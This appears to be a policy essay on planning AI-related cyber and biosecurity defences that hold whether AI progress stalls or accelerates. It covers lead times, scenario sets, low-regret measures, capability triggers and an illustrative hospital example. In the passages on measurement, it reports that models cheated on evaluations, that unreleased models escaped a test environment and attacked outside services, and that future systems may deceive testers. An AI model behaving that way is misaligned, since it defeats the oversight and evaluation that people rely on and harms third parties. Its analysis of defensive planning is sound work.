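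Preparing only for the extremes would also leave gaps. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, observes that much strategic thinking about AI has focused on human extinction or radical abundance. Many possible futures lie between these extremes, in which AI brings large benefits but also frequent accidents and misuse, each too small to count as a national catastrophe. Together these incidents could cancel out much of the benefit, and a country that limited them and recovered from them well could end up ahead of one that developed advanced AI first. Such losses could mount at any pace of progress, including one slow enough to count as a stall.

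## What security planning that holds at any pace looks like

Waiting for evidence of a new danger is safe only if the warning leaves enough time to put protection in place. A hospital that needs a week to change its passwords can wait for news of an attack elsewhere, but a navy that needs a decade to build a submarine has to start before the threat is clear. Lead times are much easier to estimate than the future of AI, so a planner with no idea how fast AI will progress can still work out which decisions can wait.

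### How long protection takes

Old software often stays in use for years after its owners have agreed to replace it. In 2014 the British government told English hospital trusts to have plans for leaving old systems such as Windows XP by April 2015. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware still disrupted at least a third of the trusts. Britain's National Audit Office found that most of the infected computers ran a newer version of Windows, for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Central systems take far longer to replace. Around 2000, the US tax authority began trying to replace its master file of individual taxpayers, which dates from the 1960s. It was still using the file 25 years later.

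Changing encryption is slow because it affects almost every system an organisation owns. Quantum computers may one day break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. The US standards agency NIST began choosing encryption methods that could resist them in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. In 2025 Britain's NCSC advised organisations to find every system that needs changing by 2028, move the most important ones by 2031 and finish by 2035.

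Major weapons take even longer. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), GAO, the US Congress's auditor, puts the average time to deliver a major new capability at over 12 years. A faster purchasing route is meant to take no more than five, but some programmes start on it with technology that is not ready. In the nuclear forces, construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, according to *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025).

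AI has moved much faster. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites METR's finding that the 50 percent time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in under two years, although the later figure has wide error bars. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that cyber capabilities double roughly every five months. The table shows how many doublings would fit into each lead time at that rate and at half that rate.

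| Measure | Lead time | Doublings at the current rate | Doublings at half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast US defence purchase | up to 5 years | 12 | 6 |
| Modest warhead change, or a full move to new encryption | about 10 years | 24 | 12 |
| Major US weapon | over 12 years | about 29 | about 14 |

Even at half the rate, AI's cyber capabilities would double six times, a 64-fold increase, during a purchase that takes five years to complete. Nobody can safely extend either trend for a decade. But progress would have to nearly stop before a planner could wait for the warning to start such a purchase.

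*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates what this could mean for a fleet of twelve submarines, which are useful as a deterrent only while they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times as fast from 2030, the ten years to 2040 would bring as much progress as a century at the old rate. Before the last submarine had made its first patrol, sensors would be 50 years ahead of what planners had expected for the end of the fleet's service. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and it comes from a company that sells AI. Engineers would also have to build the sensors and test them at sea, which AI can speed up less than calculation.

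Planners can reduce the risk by not depending on a single system. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing several ways to retaliate so that one breakthrough could not defeat them all, though they admit this could start an arms race. Buying in smaller steps would also help. According to GAO, leading commercial companies finish sooner because they develop products in stages and regularly reassess their plans.

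### How scenario sets treat a plateau

Governments and think tanks have published several sets of scenarios for AI in 2030. All four sets discussed here include a scenario in which progress is slow, and none treats that scenario as safe.

The Government Office for Science describes two slow-progress scenarios with the same AI capabilities but very different security outcomes. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing, data and current model designs. Attacks using AI are common, but defenders generally keep pace. In "Open Frontier", conflict disrupts the supply of chips, open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones, and attackers outpace defenders. Criminal groups can automate cyber campaigns that last for weeks. A defender who correctly predicted the slowdown would still not know which scenario to prepare for. The office adds that slower progress could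 make a later breakthrough more likely to surprise institutions.

CFG's *The future of AI* shows how a plateau in AI progress could end in a dangerous surprise. Its plateau scenario has two endings, which split in mid-2027 when a fictional company finishes one last, enormous training run. In one, the run brings only modest gains, investors flee, and large organisations adopt AI defences that contain rising cybercrime. In the other, the run succeeds, and an open-weight developer matches the result four months later. By December a group of researchers has removed that model's safeguards, and ransomware then overwhelms shops, delivery networks and local governments. The story is the same until the training run ends, so a plan made during the plateau has to work in both endings.

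Cass-Beggs and da Mota reach a similar view in *AI National Security Scenarios*, written for Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). They drew on a March 2025 workshop with about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. They use "stall" for a true plateau, in which AI in 2030 is barely better than in 2026, and "plateau" for a marked slowdown. They treat the slowdown as largely interchangeable with fast progress, because nobody living through it could be confident that it would last, unless governments impose it and can guarantee it.

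| Scenario set | Advice for the slow case |
|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Spread the use of AI, support displaced workers, strengthen cyber and biological defences, and tighten rules on autonomous weapons |
| CFG | General advice for all scenarios: test policies against each of them and build resilience |
| Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* | General advice: consider the full range, from a stall to acceleration |
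| Government Office for Science | None, because the scenarios leave out British policy so that departments can test their own |

The paper by Hobbs and colleagues comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The paper found too little evidence to rule out any of its four paths for AI progress and assigned them no probabilities. Its analysis stops at October 2025, so the AI in its stall scenario is weaker than the models on sale in late 2026.

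Only the CIGI set gives advice specific to a stall. It recommends cyber and biological defences both for a stall and for rapid progress, and for rapid progress it adds monitoring of AI research and a way to slow or pause development. The defences recommended in both cases are a reasonable first list of measures that do not depend on the pace of AI.

### Measures that pay off anyway

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The Institute for Progress replied with 23 measures for the United States to take now, although it is unsure whether automated research will speed up AI or whether slowing it would be wise. In its view, a measure should meet five criteria:

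1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. It does not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

An early-warning system for disease easily meets the third criterion, which is the test for a low-regret measure. The institute wants the US government to spend $80 million a year to add genetic sequencing to existing checks of travellers, wastewater and patients. The system would detect natural outbreaks as well as engineered ones, so it would be useful even if no terrorist ever used AI. It also has to be in place before an attack, because vaccines and protective equipment take longer to make and distribute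 than a pathogen takes to spread.

"Operation Patchlight" would be a three-year national effort to use frontier AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software. It would give free computing and AI security tools to people who defend critical infrastructure. The institute expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which was then about four months away. AISI's November result for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests this forecast was about right. A three-year programme could not have been ready in time, but its repairs would last, especially if AI progress plateaued.

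The institute also proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and earlier suggested a staff of 184. CAISI would place people inside AI companies and report directly to a senior official. It would still be useful if progress stalled, since someone would have to test open-weight models as they caught up with the leading ones.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) calls its whole list "low-regret", but the label is harder to defend for some items. Tighter controls on chip exports cost American companies sales whatever happens to AI, and China may respond to them as part of a race. Their benefit depends largely on how valuable a lead in AI turns out to be. A planner who wants measures that hold at any pace should apply the third criterion to each item separately.

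### Plans triggered by measured capability

Some measures are too costly or disruptive to adopt before they are needed. A plan can tie these to a measured capability instead of a date, so that the defender acts early if AI advances quickly and saves the money if it does not. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to draw up "if-then" commitments with AI companies, which would trigger an agreed response when AI reaches a set level of capability or risk.

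A trigger works only if

m + d + l < w

- m is the time needed to measure the capability and publish the result.
- d is the time needed to decide and find the money.
- l is the lead time of the measure.
- w is the warning, the time between the first measurable sign and the first serious attack.

Suppose a defender watches closed models and worries about attackers who use open-weight ones. The lag that AISI and CAISI found on cyber tests would give that defender about four to seven months of warning. If testing takes one month and a decision another, a defensive measure must take less than two months to be ready in time at the short end of that range, and very few large projects are that quick.

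A defender can gain time by setting the trigger lower. If a capability doubles every five months and the whole response takes ten months, the trigger should be a quarter of the dangerous level. If the response takes five years, the trigger would have to be 1/4,096 of that level, and reaching it would give the defender almost no information. Slow projects, such as the move to new encryption, therefore need dates rather than triggers.

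In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Center for a New American Security, November 2025), Egan, Michaels and Withers ask the US government to develop three capacities that bear on this inequality. Situational awareness, the ability to detect and understand new AI capabilities, gives earlier warning. They would support it with more money for CAISI, protection for whistleblowers, and a plan to make companies share information if voluntary sharing fails. Policy agility speeds up decisions. Officials would write contingency plans before a crisis and keep Congress informed of the options.

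Incident response, the last capacity, limits the damage when the warning comes too late. It includes regular exercises with AI companies, updated instructions for responders and a review after each serious incident. Egan and colleagues call a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks because effective protection takes time to develop. They also fear that a disaster could turn the public against AI, as the Three Mile Island accident turned it against nuclear power.

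Several indicators could serve as triggers:

| Indicator | What it can warn of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models' results on simulated networks | What open-weight models may do some months later | Few tests include people defending the network |
| Open-weight models' results on the same networks | What any attacker can already do | Gives little time to respond |
| Cost of a working attack | How many criminals can afford one | Advertised prices may be below the real cost |
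| Time from a software fix to the first attack on unpatched machines | How quickly updates must reach users | Misses attacks that nobody detects |
| Reported breaches | Harm that is already occurring | Arrives after the damage |

The best plans combine an early indicator with a later one. A good result from a closed model could trigger cheap preparations, and a similar result from an open-weight model could trigger the larger spending. This limits how much money is spent on false alarms.

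Even a well-designed trigger can fail if the measurements are wrong. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have set off a trigger at a 24-hour time horizon depends on how METR counts the attempts in which the model cheated. GPT-5.3 Codex passed eight hours on cyber tasks only on a second attempt with a larger budget, so a tester with little money would have missed that it had crossed a trigger set at that level. An estimate that is too low by a factor of two delays the trigger by one doubling time, or about five months, which could use up all the warning.

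Late measurements are just as harmful. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face. A trigger that depends on tests of released models gives no protection against models still inside a company. The institute says that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that future systems may be able to deceive their testers.

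Sudden jumps can also skip the trigger altogether. On AISI's hardest network, success went from none to complete between one model and the next, so a rule triggered by a 20 percent success rate would have given no warning. Partial progress would make a better trigger. Better defences also make late measurement less dangerous, because models must then be more capable to do serious harm.

### Five decisions for a hospital network

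Suppose a hospital network is considering five security measures for the next five years and compares them in three cases. In the slow case, the frontier stalls now, but open-weight models still catch up with it. In the steady case, progress continues at its present rate. In the sudden case, a capability jump reaches attackers during the second year. The costs and losses, in millions of dollars, are invented for illustration.

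| Measure | Time to put in place | Cost | Loss averted: slow | Loss averted: steady | Loss averted: sudden | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt updates, two-step login and a network divided into sections | 9 months | 4 | 6 | 12 | 15 | Do now |
| Offline backups and practice at working without computers | 4 months | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | Do now |
| Replacing machines that no longer receive updates | 5 years | 10 | 11 | 18 | 13 | Start now |
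| Software that automatically cuts off infected sections | 9 months to install, 2 weeks to switch on | 1 to install, 3 to run | 1 | 7 | 12 | Install now, switch on at a trigger |
| A team that attacks the network with each new frontier model | 1 month | 5 | 2 | 9 | 10 | Start now, drop if a plateau holds |

Updates and backups are worthwhile in every case because they stop attacks that criminals already carry out. Backups are most valuable in the sudden case because they work even if nobody recognises a new kind of attack, and a ward that can work on paper for a week can survive almost any attack.

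Replacing old scanners and laboratory machines is a closer decision. It prevents less loss in the sudden case than in the steady one because the work is unfinished when the jump comes. In the slow case it saves barely more than its cost of 10, and at a cost of 12 it would lose money. Waiting for a trigger would not help, since no trigger gives five years' notice. The hospitals could lower the cost by replacing most machines when they wear out, buying only models with guaranteed updates, and keeping the old machines on a separate section of the network until they are replaced.

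The hospitals should wait to turn on automatic isolation, because a false alarm could harm patients. Suppose a sudden jump has a 15 percent chance and the slow case is the only alternative. Running the software from the start would cost 4 and avert an average of 2.65, for an average net loss of 1.35. Installing it but waiting for the trigger to run it would gain an average of 0.35 if the trigger always worked. That gain disappears if the trigger misses more than about a quarter of jumps, so the hospitals should install the software only if they trust their indicator.

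The hospitals also have to define the trigger exactly. Suppose their staff need eight hours to contain an intruder who arrives at night, and the rule is to switch on the software once a closed model can take over a comparable test network in less time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's hardest network took less than eight hours, so the hospitals should act now if the rule uses the fastest run. If it uses the median, they should wait, because the median run took almost 16 hours. Another improvement as large as the one from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra would bring the median below six hours.

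With the software already installed, the response would take about two and a half months: one month to measure, one to decide and two weeks to switch it on. That fits within four months, the shortest likely warning. If the hospitals also had to install the software, the response would take eleven and a half months, which is too slow even for a seven-month warning.

The testing team is worth paying for only while new models keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed. If the best scores stayed flat for about a year and open-weight models had caught up, the hospitals could end the contract and check only new software and equipment. They should keep the right to bring the team back within a month. If a closed model then ended the plateau, the hospitals could take a month to measure it and another to decide, and the team could start work about three months after the plateau ended, probably before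 an open-weight model matched the closed one.
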